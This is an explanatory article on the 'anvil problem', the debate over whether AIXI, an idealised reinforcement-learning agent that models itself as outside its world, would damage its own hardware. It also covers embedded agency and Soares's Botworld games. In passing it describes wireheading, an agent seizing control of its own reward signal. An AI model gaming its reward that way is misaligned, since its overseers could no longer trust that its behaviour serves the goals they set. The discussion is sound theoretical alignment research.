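# The anvil problem: why idealised reinforcement-learning agents might destroy their own hardware

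## AIXI and the claim that it would drop an anvil on itself

The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of its world, learns from what it observes, and at every step takes the action with the highest expected reward. It can use unlimited computation. The model places the agent outside its world, and the two exchange only actions, observations and rewards. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that such an agent would at some point drop an anvil on its head, because it could not foresee that an event in the world might change its computation. Hutter and others dispute this, and much of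 the dispute is about what the definition of AIXI includes.

Nobody can build AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal against which to compare real systems. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that a practical approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

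### Actions, percepts and reward

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as moving a robot's arm. It then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_t$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward might be $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action.

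The agent tries to get a high total reward over the long run. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma_t$ and require the factors to have a finite sum. With $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much. A simpler alternative is a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, with rewards counted in full up to step $m$ and ignored after it.

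In this theory, an environment $\nu$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts, given the agent's actions. We write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar is important to the anvil problem because the actions to its right are inputs from outside the environment, which assigns them no probabilities.

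### The definition of AIXI

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. AIXI does not know it, and therefore works with a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ that contains every environment whose probabilities some computer program can approximate ever more closely from below. Each environment gets a prior weight according to its simplicity. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, and the usual choice of weight, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as the natural one, is built from 2 to the power of minus that length. One extra bit of program halves the weight. The weighted sum over all environments is the universal mixture:

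$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Learning consists of Bayes' rule. Once percepts arrive, the rule multiplies each environment's prior weight by the probability which that environment gave to them, and divides by the probability which the whole mixture gave to them:

$$w_\nu(\text{history}) = 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \frac{\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

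A simplified example has a box with two buttons and only two hypotheses about it. In environment A, which needs a 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In environment B, which needs 13 bits, the rewards are swapped. A starts with $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of B, so the agent gives A a probability of 8/9 and presses the left button. If the reward is 0, this contradicts A, so A's weight drops permanently to zero and the agent presses the right button from then on. AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments.

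Its choice of action also has to take account of everything that might follow. For a fixed lifetime $m$, Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer that runs an environment program $q$ on the agent's actions and returns percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that produce a given sequence of percepts, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. That sequence includes the percepts already received, so the sum excludes every program that contradicts them. The bracket contains the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the last step to the present one, averaging over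 what the agent might perceive and choosing the best action at each step. AIXI performs the first action of the resulting plan, receives a percept, and repeats the whole calculation. The formula also covers environments with randomness, because Hutter treats each one as a mixture of deterministic environments.

Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class halt, or run for ever without producing another percept. After a certain history, such a program might give one percept a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned. This makes it a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of the possible continuations may sum to less than 1, rather than exactly 1 as in an ordinary probability measure. The theory keeps semimeasures because no general method can identify these programs in advance. Leike and Hutter also point out that the underlying prior without them is not even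 limit computable, which means that no algorithm produces a series of guesses that settles on its values. Some authors read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the "death interpretation".

AIXI is incomputable because no algorithm can determine the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Leike and Hutter proved that finite computation can approximate it only if the agent settles for nearly optimal actions and value is suitably defined. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, runs every candidate decision program up to length $l$ for at most time $t$ at each step and takes the best output. Its computation time per step grows as $2^l \cdot t$.

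### Where the agent's own future enters the formula

In the one-line definition, AIXI's later actions $a_{k+1}$ to $a_m$ come from the max operators. They do not come from the environment program $q$, which only receives them as input. Leike and Hutter's general definition of value makes the point still plainer. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, from step $t$ on, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} \left(\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\right) \nu(e_{1:m} \mid e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{1:m}), \qquad a_i := \pi(e_{<i}) \text{ for all } i \ge t$$

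where $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discount factors that remain. AIXI is the policy with the highest such value when the mixture $\xi$ takes the place of $\nu$. The condition at the far right is the one that matters here. At every future step, the action is whatever the policy returns for the percepts up to that step. Suppose that in some environment lightning strikes the agent's computer at step 50. The environment can settle what the agent perceives at step 51. It cannot settle what the policy returns at step 51, and the formula has no place for a probability that the policy will by then have turned into a different one. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, puts the consequence in words: the definition assumes that the agent will go on choosing the reward-maximising action up to its horizon, even where the destruction of its hardware was predictable.

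AIXI can still learn and adapt under a fixed policy, because the policy contains a response to every possible history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, with a policy "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They cite a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing his thoughts. If his character loses an arm or dies, he loses points but can plan his next move as clearly as before.

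Demski and Garrabrant (2018) drew this player in *Embedded Agents* as a cartoon figure named Alexei, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls both Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it acts in. Embedded agents have since become the subject of their own research programme.

AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses in a second way. Every environment in $\mathcal{M}$ can at least be approximated from below by a program, but AIXI is harder to compute than that. No hypothesis can therefore contain an exact working copy of AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their list of the theory's shortcomings. This gap is separate from the first, because a bounded agent could be simple enough for its own hypotheses to include a copy of it and still plan on the assumption that its policy stays the same whatever happens.

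### Yudkowsky's statement and its parts

The anvil first appeared in a blog comment that Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008 below his own essay *Qualitatively Confused*. A reader had remarked that with enough computing time one could build a working AI from AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that people often say this, but it is not true. He wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would both sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event that "could change the computational structure of their own operations". He explained that the agent would be testing a hypothesis that predicted a reward for the act. He added that AIXI cannot comprehend drugs, let alone suicide, and that its mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost.

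The same comment raised two further objections to AIXItl, both unrelated to the anvil. A world with enough computing power to run AIXItl would also contain other programs of similar size, which it could not model. AIXItl also depends on a theorem-prover, which Yudkowsky called magical, to show that its candidate policies never overestimate the reward they will get.

The passage is very short and gives no derivation. No physical machine can run an incomputable agent, so the claim has to concern AIXItl, some other approximation, or an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. The anvil stands for any act that harms the hardware or software on which the agent runs. Later writers have sometimes used the name "anvil problem" differently. Fox quotes a 2012 chapter that he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, in which the problem is that AIXI "would not care" if an anvil were about to fall on it.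 This is a weaker claim than saying that AIXI would drop the anvil on itself.

Self-damage also differs from wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal and may well keep its hardware intact. The word "drugs" blurs this distinction because Hutter and Yudkowsky seem to use it differently. Hutter uses it for hacking the reward system and lists it separately from suicide. He thinks AIXI would probably abstain, since an early death would leave it with little long-term reward. Yudkowsky presumably meant a substance that changes how the agent thinks. Hutter also assumes that AIXI can count death as a loss, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky denies.

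The original statement runs together three claims, each of which can be true or false on its own account:

1. AIXI has no hypothesis in which events in the world alter its own computation.
2. AIXI therefore misjudges actions that would damage the machine it runs on.
3. An agent built to this design will in fact damage itself.

The claim about missing hypotheses is about how AIXI is defined, and the formulas above confirm it. Environments take actions as given and produce percepts, and the policy supplies the actions. *The Problem with AIXI*, a later essay that restates Yudkowsky's case, describes a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. Hutter describes his own agent in much the same terms in the video-game comparison he co-wrote.

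AIXI could still judge the anvil correctly. The mixture includes some environments in which the agent drops the anvil, collects a reward and carries on, and others in which every reward after the drop is 0. Environments of the second kind do not represent a broken computer, but they give the correct total reward for an agent that no longer exists. If they carried most of the weight, AIXI would leave the anvil alone. A commenter under *Qualitatively Confused* made roughly this objection, and expected the environments that reward anvil-dropping to become vanishingly improbable before long. Partial damage is harder to handle. If the anvil wrecks half the processor and the robot keeps moving but sends poor commands to its limbs, the formula still values that future as though the best possible commands would follow. This error remains unless some other hypothesis in the class can imitate the effect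 of the damage from outside.

The prediction that the agent will harm itself requires further assumptions. AIXI receives no separate reward for novelty. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores only where the information is likely to raise its expected reward, and it stops once it is certain enough. It would therefore drop the anvil "just to see what happens" only if that had the highest expected total reward of all the available actions. This condition can be demanding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and receives 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 50. In environment A, dropping the anvil gives a reward of 1 at that step and 0.5 at each later step, for a total of 50.5. In environment B, dropping it gives no reward at that step or any later one. If these are the only two possibilities, AIXI drops the anvil when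 the probability of A exceeds 50/50.5, or about 99 per cent. If dropping the anvil in A instead gave a reward of 1 at every remaining step, any probability above 50 per cent would be enough.

The result depends on the weights, which depend on the prior and the agent's experience. Another commenter in the thread observed that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this does not prove it would destroy itself. AIXI could also destroy itself without the blind spot that Yudkowsky identified. Hutter expects that AIXI would probably commit suicide if its teachers had raised it to believe in an eternal heaven of maximal reward, and would probably refrain if they had raised it to believe in hell.

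## The case that AIXI cannot foresee its own destruction

In his 2008 comment, Yudkowsky stated his conclusion without deriving it. The fullest attempt to derive it is *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay the writer Rob Bensinger published six years later. It is a dialogue in which Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes one repair after another, and Bensinger, speaking partly for Yudkowsky, explains why he thinks each would fail. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have added to the case. Nate Soares worked out games in which an agent's own hardware affects its score, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treated AIXI's blind spot as part of a wider gap in the theory of rational agents.

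These arguments all start from an assumption in AIXI's definition, which Yudkowsky (2015) restates, that its future selves will keep learning and maximising reward as it does now, up to the horizon. A falling anvil makes that assumption false. A defender of AIXI could accept this and still hope that such a powerful learner would find the right behaviour some other way. Much of Bensinger's essay tries to show that more data would not help it do so.

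### A sensor pointed at the agent's own memory

Xia's first repair is to give AIXI more information about itself. Hutter's equations don't limit what percepts can contain, so engineers could add a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors as a 0 or a 1. AIXI would then learn how its body relates to its surroundings and how its computation correlates with the state of its hardware. In Xia's view, the self-model becomes part of the environment program, and AIXI needs no new kind of hypothesis.

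Bensinger accepts that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly, but he denies that this solves the problem, because AIXI's calculation treats the readings and its future actions differently. The readings are percepts, which the environment supplies. Each future action is $a_i = \pi(e_{<i})$, the policy's response to the complete history of percepts. A physical machine can only compute its response from what its memory cells contain. If damage corrupts the stored history $e_{<i}$ into $e'_{<i}$, the machine will carry out $\pi(e'_{<i})$, while AIXI has planned for $\pi(e_{<i})$.

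For example, suppose a robot running AIXI reads the combination of a safe at step 10 and can open the safe at step 60 for a reward of 1. The shortest route to the safe passes a magnet that will erase the robot's memory. AIXI has watched the scanner long enough to know which cells will read 0 afterwards. But it plans as though it will enter the right combination at step 60, because the percept from step 10 is still part of the history that the formula passes to the policy. It takes the short route and cannot open the safe.

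AIXI could avoid this mistake if it gave enough weight to an environment in which the robot's arm presses the wrong keys after contact with a magnet. It would need evidence for that environment, but evidence about memory damage is hard to gather. Bensinger raises this objection to training AIXI with punishments, because an agent learns little from tampering that it is made to forget.

The same gap means that AIXI has no reason of its own to upgrade its processor. An upgrade would affect the world by changing what the machine does later, but AIXI's calculation has no term for that change in the machine's behaviour. Bensinger expects that AIXI would at best make the changes people had rewarded it for.

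### Watching other minds break

People avoid death even though they have never died. Xia points out that people, too, struggle to predict the effects of changes to themselves that they have never tried, and Bensinger partly agrees. He could not say in any detail what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him. But he could study its effects on other people, mice or simulated brains and apply the results to himself, because he sees himself as the same kind of thing, "one mind among many". In the same way, he can learn something about his own death from the deaths of others.

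Human brains are computable as far as anyone knows, so AIXI can predict them at least as well as a person can, including what happens to them under an anvil. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot foresee its own destruction in the same way, because no hypothesis in its class places AIXI's own computation among the things that an anvil can stop. In a comment below the essay he wrote that AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which part of the world is oneself, which even a complete physical description of the world can leave out.

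Bensinger traces this to a fixed rule in the model that whatever symbol an environment program prints is what AIXI perceives. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its perception is a state of a machine inside the simulated world, so it cannot come to believe that the perception would end with that machine. Bensinger wants an agent to treat links between perceptions and physical states as revisable hypotheses, which he calls bridge hypotheses. He concedes that he has no formal version, but others have tried to build such agents.

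One odd consequence is that if two physically identical AIXI machines shared a room, neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computation from the other's. If an anvil destroyed one, the survivor would keep receiving percepts. As one commenter observed, the destruction would reach it as a new input no different in kind from any other.

Another commenter proposed a harder test. Several AIXItl machines stand in a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can read the others' percepts and rewards through a socket. After some years, the shortest program that explains all of one machine's percepts might compute them by the same rule as its neighbours' percepts. Somebody then drops an anvil on one machine, and the others plug in and read garbage. If a survivor expected that an anvil would make its own percepts garbage too, it would have a reason to avoid anvils.

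This scenario weakens the argument from other minds, although nobody has shown that the shortest program would take this form. The survivor only needs to expect worthless percepts and low rewards, and its hypothesis class certainly contains environments that deliver them. It does not need to believe that its policy could end. Bensinger has therefore identified an inference that people make and AIXI cannot make in the same way, but AIXI may still have a substitute for it.

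Bensinger responded to a related proposal, in which AIXI discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own choices. He agreed that AIXI could study this computer and learn to improve it. But he argued that AIXI would treat it as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would not expect any change to it to destroy AIXI's own inputs, outputs or working memory. AIXI would therefore experiment on it much less carefully than a person would experiment on an object he believed to be himself.

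### What AIXI expects after the anvil

An agent that always predicts further percepts must predict something for the moments after impact. Bensinger admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would predict, and that the answer would depend on its past. An AIXI that has only ever seen a laboratory would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If dirt has sometimes clouded its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. If it has learned a lot about its hardware, it might behave like something immortal locked inside a metal case, and expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy arm is gone.

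Bensinger compares this with people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind while total destruction of the brain frees it. If people can reach that conclusion even though death is among the hypotheses they can consider, he sees little reason to trust AIXI to avoid it, even if its teachers have taught it to value its influence on the world.

His argument does not depend on any single one of these guesses. What matters is the average reward that AIXI expects after the anvil, compared with the reward it expects if it leaves the anvil alone. An illustrative example, with numbers chosen for simplicity, shows how little it might take. Normal life pays 0.5 per step, and 100 steps remain, so leaving the anvil alone is worth 50. AIXI gives a probability of 90 per cent to environments in which dropping the anvil changes nothing about its pay, and 10 per cent to environments in which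 its pay afterwards rises to 1 per step. Dropping the anvil is then worth

$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 100 = 55$$

and AIXI drops it. In reality the machine breaks and collects nothing.

Now suppose AIXI assigns probability $p$ to a further possibility, that percepts stop after the impact and the remaining value is 0. The rest of its beliefs keep the same proportions. Dropping the anvil is now worth $(1-p) \times 55$, which falls below 50 once $p$ exceeds $1/11$, or about 9 per cent, so AIXI then leaves the anvil alone. One of the main points in dispute is whether AIXI holds such a belief, and how strongly.

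The threshold depends on how likely double reward is under the other hypotheses. If that chance is $q$ instead of 10 per cent, AIXI refrains when $p$ exceeds $q/(1+q)$. With $q$ at 1 per cent, AIXI refrains if it thinks the chance of death is more than about 1 per cent. $p$ also includes the probability of environments in which percepts continue but every later reward is 0. A loss that AIXI expects to repair would hardly deter it. If it expected to lose only one step's reward from a bad result, that outcome would still be worth 49.5. Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI takes every loss to be recoverable would matter most here, if he is right.

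### Why a hypothesis of death gets little weight

Xia next tries to add death to the hypothesis class directly, by letting programs print a third symbol, 2, that stands for death. Bensinger replies that the label does nothing by itself, since AIXI would predict a 2 and then predict more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore also deletes every program in which anything other than death follows death, or, more simply, admits programs that halt. (Some programs in Hutter's own class already stop producing percepts, and a later formal theory of death builds on them.) The class now contains the right hypothesis, and Bensinger's objection shifts to how much weight AIXI gives it.

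He starts with the shortest program that reproduces everything AIXI has perceived and then continues in the same way. A program that reproduces the same percepts but halts when an anvil lands needs an extra rule, which makes it longer. If the rule adds 20 bits, for example, the halting program starts with $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the other program's weight. Until the impact, both programs predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Only observing the impact itself could favour the halting program, and that would be too late. If a single rival held all the remaining weight, the halting program could reach the 9 per cent of the earlier example only if its extra rule added no more than about 3.3 bits.

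Xia makes the good reply that an endless run of 0s can sometimes be the simplest continuation. Given the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for example, AIXI should strongly expect 2 and then 0 for ever. Bensinger grants this case but doubts that a real agent's history would ever look like it. By the time AIXI stands at the edge of a cliff, its history is a complicated mix of observations and rewards in which every run of 0s has eventually given way to a 1 and every punishment has eventually stopped. He compares AIXI to a person who has burned and cut himself in several unlikely ways while making toast one morning, and who would still not conclude that one more attempt will end the universe.

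Bensinger also doesn't accept the finite horizon as a stand-in for death, because the programmers set AIXI's last step in advance and an accident can come long before it. AIXI with a fixed lifetime gives no value to anything after that step, which Xia considers as good as being dead.

A commenter with a background in Bayesian statistics challenged the claim about program length, on which this argument mainly depends. He argued that AIXI would have learned a general model of physics before anyone handed it an anvil, and that in this model a smashed computer does nothing. A program that predicts normal experience afterwards, he said, must make an exception for AIXI's own computer, which makes the program longer. Another commenter answered that every program AIXI gives significant weight must single out that computer anyway, because the program has to specify where AIXI's percepts come from.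 The first commenter replied that AIXI can learn this special treatment from evidence, whereas the idea that its percepts survive the computer is false.

Neither side calculated any program lengths, and the answer may well depend on details that neither specified. When the simulated camera breaks, a program that simulates physics and reads AIXI's percepts off that camera might return a black image, random noise or nothing, and it must also handle the reward somehow. The penalty that Bensinger describes applies to a program that needs a separate instruction for death. If the rule for reading percepts fails automatically when the hardware does, there may be no penalty. Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

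Another reader asked why it matters if AIXI sometimes destroys itself, since pain trains people to avoid most fatal mistakes and a suicidal AIXI would only waste money. Bensinger replied by distinguishing errors caused by missing data from errors caused by a bad prior. Any learner makes the first kind, and more experience reduces them. AIXI is supposed to be an ideal because it makes only that kind. If its prior is biased against the truth about its own hardware, an agent built on it might never outgrow the error, even if the error rarely caused damage. This is a reason to reject AIXI as an ideal even if training could keep its physical copies intact.

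### A world that contains AIXI

A separate argument is that AIXI is incomputable, so no environment in its hypothesis class can contain an exact working copy of it. If someone did build AIXI, the true environment would contain such a copy and would therefore lie outside the class. The learning problem would then not be realizable, meaning that the true process would not be among the learner's hypotheses.

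The standard guarantees for AIXI depend on realizability, which means that the true environment is among its hypotheses. The true environment then starts with some fixed positive weight, which is enough for AIXI's predictions to approach the true probabilities for the actions it actually takes. Without realizability, AIXI may still find a hypothesis that predicts well, but these theorems don't guarantee it. *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties of agents that are part of their world, lists the loss of such guarantees as a basic problem for any agent smaller than its environment.

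Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that the difficulty remains for the bounded approximations that a real machine would have to run. He imagines a predictor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between percepts. Running all these programs takes the predictor itself more than $t$ steps between percepts. The world containing the predictor must carry out those steps too, so that world also exceeds the limit. In Soares's words, the predictor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising $l$ and $t$ does not help, because the predictor's computing time grows with them.

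Xia objects that a small program can contain general truths about a much larger one, just as a person can think about a galaxy. AIXI's hypotheses even include simulations of human scientists who understand what an anvil does to a computer. Bensinger answers that such a program is of little use unless AIXI has a reason to rely on it. Programs gain weight by predicting percepts, and for every program that reasons correctly about hardware, he expects there to be a simpler one that has made the same predictions so far but will make different ones later. This repeats the argument about program length, so the statistician's objection applies equally here.

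The computability argument alone does not show that AIXI will fail to learn what it needs to know to protect its hardware. It shows only that AIXI lacks an exact self-model, so the proof that it will learn this no longer applies. People cannot fully simulate their own brains either, but they avoid falling anvils because they know roughly that a crushed brain does not work. A program far smaller than AIXI can encode the corresponding fact about computers.

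### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant are less concerned with AIXI's faults than with the lack of a replacement. *Embedded Agency* presents AIXI as something of a foil, a model they feel they understand, and contrasts Alexei, AIXI's cartoon counterpart, with a robot named Emmy. Alexei can hold his whole video game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes.

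Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a fully detailed, accurate model of it. She can think about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and in this picture, the fact that an anvil can break those parts is enough to explain why she should worry about anvils.

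The two researchers divide the study of agents like Emmy into four overlapping subproblems: embedded world-models, decision theory, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The first bears most directly on self-damage. It concerns how an agent can model a world that is larger than the agent and includes it, which Bensinger argues AIXI cannot do.

Emmy faces a problem in decision theory because she has to work out what would happen if she dropped the anvil. This is easy for Alexei, whose actions are inputs to the game, because he can imagine the result of any input. Emmy's action, however, is a fact about the world she is part of. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not drop the anvil, the event has probability zero, and the usual formula for the consequences of dropping it divides zero by zero.

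*Embedded Agency* illustrates a worse difficulty with an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. With enough time to search, it proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid, because the agent does not take the ten and any statement about what follows from taking it is therefore true by default. In principle, a self-modelling agent could find a similar proof that leaving the anvil alone is the worse choice. AIXI does not have this problem, because its actions come from outside the environment and it can compare them without contradiction. Removing the barrier between agent and world would therefore eliminate one cause of self-damage but might introduce another.

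Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor. An agent's future self, after an upgrade or an injury, is such a successor, and the present agent has to judge whether that successor will still pursue the same goals. AIXI never makes this judgment because it assumes its successor is itself. Subsystem alignment, which deals with parts of an agent that work against the whole, is the least relevant to the anvil problem.

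### A game that AIXI cannot win from the inside

Soares devised a game in which an agent has to alter its own program to win. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a computer whose contents are part of the simulated world. The game lasts five steps on a board of two cells. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo that robots hold in the left cell at the end.

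Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop his on the same step. Simulating Rob's whole program to check would take too much computation, so Omega inspects the first eight registers of his computer. It agrees to the trade only if they contain a short, transparent program that waits, drops the cargo and waits again. Rob must therefore move next to Omega, replace whatever normally makes his decisions with this simple program, and let it run for a turn. He can then load a different program, pick up Omega's cargo on the fourth step and carry it home on the fifth. A short program written only for this purpose wins every time by following these steps.

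Soares then supposes that Rob runs AIXItl and plays the game repeatedly, keeping his memory between rounds. No matter how large the AIXItl is or how long it trains, it never collects the 100 dollars, because it controls only the output register, which holds Rob's next move. The other registers contain AIXItl itself, and it runs the same program at every step. The full AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld that could run it.

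Soares acknowledges that one can always design a game to defeat a particular agent, but he argues that this game does not single out AIXItl, and that a capable agent able to change its own code should be able to read Omega's program and work out what it requires. He also accepts that an AIXItl outside Botworld, if given the task of choosing Rob's program, would find a winning one. He thinks this confirms the diagnosis, because the same algorithm fails only when it runs on hardware inside the world. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code might help, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not cover it.

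The Botworld game is limited evidence for the anvil problem. It shows that an agent's hardware can affect its reward by a route that AIXI does not control, but it does not show AIXI choosing to harm that hardware. Rob loses because none of his available actions changes the registers that matter, so an agent with the same single output would lose even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate. In the anvil case, the fatal action is available, and the objection is that AIXI would misjudge it.

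A second game by Soares, called Heating Up, comes closer to the anvil problem because computing itself has consequences. An agent faces a box of ten prizes that allows each agent to take one. The agent can take its prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open for a reward of 10, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the agent's action, so it cannot make the reward depend on how much computation the agent used to choose it. Soares concludes that Hutter's framework cannot express the game.

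AIXItl would do badly at this task because it runs through its enormous list of candidate programs at every step, whatever the situation, and would overheat before choosing anything. After enough rounds it would learn, correctly, that boxes of this kind never give it a reward, but it would have no hypothesis under which computing less would have earned it the prize. The same would be true if the heat ruined its own processor instead of the prizes.

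## The case that AIXI can learn to protect its hardware

Hutter accepts that AIXI is a dualist but has always denied that it would drop an anvil on its head. He points out that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly managed fine. Cole Wyeth, who works with him on the theory of AIXI, was sceptical at first but now holds a qualified version of this view. Several readers of Bensinger's essay argued for something similar. On this view, AIXI only has to predict that its rewards will be lower if the anvil falls, not believe that the machine under the anvil is doing its thinking.

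A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with Hutter explained how AIXI might arrive at such a prediction. Just as a person writing on paper can see the pen, the hand and the words, an AIXI with a camera would see its own arm carrying out its actions, and its search for short explanations would turn these observations into a model of its body. The commenter made a possible exception for the hardware that produces and stores the actions. The anvil problem is mainly about that hardware, so a defence of AIXI has to show that AIXI can learn enough about it too.

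AIXI's hypothesis class already contains environments that behave as if its hardware were damaged. Another commenter described programs that accept one more action from AIXI, then ignore all its later ones and let a subroutine control the robot. If the subroutine behaves like a half-wrecked processor, the program correctly predicts the clumsy movements and lost rewards. AIXI would then expect its own later commands to achieve nothing. An anonymous AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger argued more generally that if choosing one action has the effect of another from step 718 onwards, that is a different environment, and AIXI has a hypothesis for it as long as the change is computable.

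The harder task is to give such hypotheses enough weight before an accident. One commenter imagined an AIXI running on several data-sharing machines in different cities. It could discover that destroying the New York machine leaves it unable to see or move anything there. A sceptic asked why it would care about a blank picture from New York. The commenter replied that it would care if its goals became harder to achieve, and that otherwise even an agent with a perfectly accurate view of itself would have no reason to care.

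This reply explains how AIXI could come to value each machine as a useful tool. It does not settle what AIXI would expect to happen if it lost the last one, because after every earlier loss it could still see and act elsewhere. Bensinger's critics think AIXI would extrapolate correctly. The commenter who had imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs match its own choices argued that AIXI would expect its outputs to stop affecting its later inputs if the computer were destroyed. AIXI would then have reason to be careful, even if it expected the inputs to continue.

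Soares disagreed in the discussion below *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, his post about the Botworld game. He granted that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory correlate with its reasoning, but said it "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code. One opponent tried to describe in detail the program that AIXI would come to believe in, a simulation of the room, the robot, its camera and its circuits. This led the opponent to concede that there was a boundary after all. AIXI inserts each candidate action by setting the voltage on the simulated robot's output wire. Even if a laser cut the simulated robot in half between the camera and that wire, AIXI's chosen voltage would still appear on the wire.

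Soares also recognised that AIXI might learn to block cosmic rays simply because lower rewards tended to follow them, while still believing that its memory had nothing to do with its reasoning. He thought this would be a lucky coincidence and would fail in some situations. Defenders of AIXI have to show that suitable training could make this behaviour dependable.

Another reader of his post proposed a wrapper around AIXItl. The wrapper gives AIXItl the robot's configuration as its percept and treats AIXItl's action as a program for the robot to run. When the program finishes, the wrapper reloads AIXItl from a backup. The reader argued that a machine running AIXItl could then rewrite its own code, although AIXItl itself would remain unchanged. But the reader conceded that AIXItl would still not understand that it might die, and that the environment could damage the backup.

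### Punishments and pain

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia borrows Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. A punishment button would work the same way. The trainer lowers AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and raises it for each step away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI then needs no concept of death to avoid these dangers, because it expects less reward for approaching them.

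Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning. If a robot's job is to find a cure for cancer, a trainer can punish it whenever it goes near a cliff. But a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement could destroy it, and small punishments are a poor way to teach exactly the right movements.

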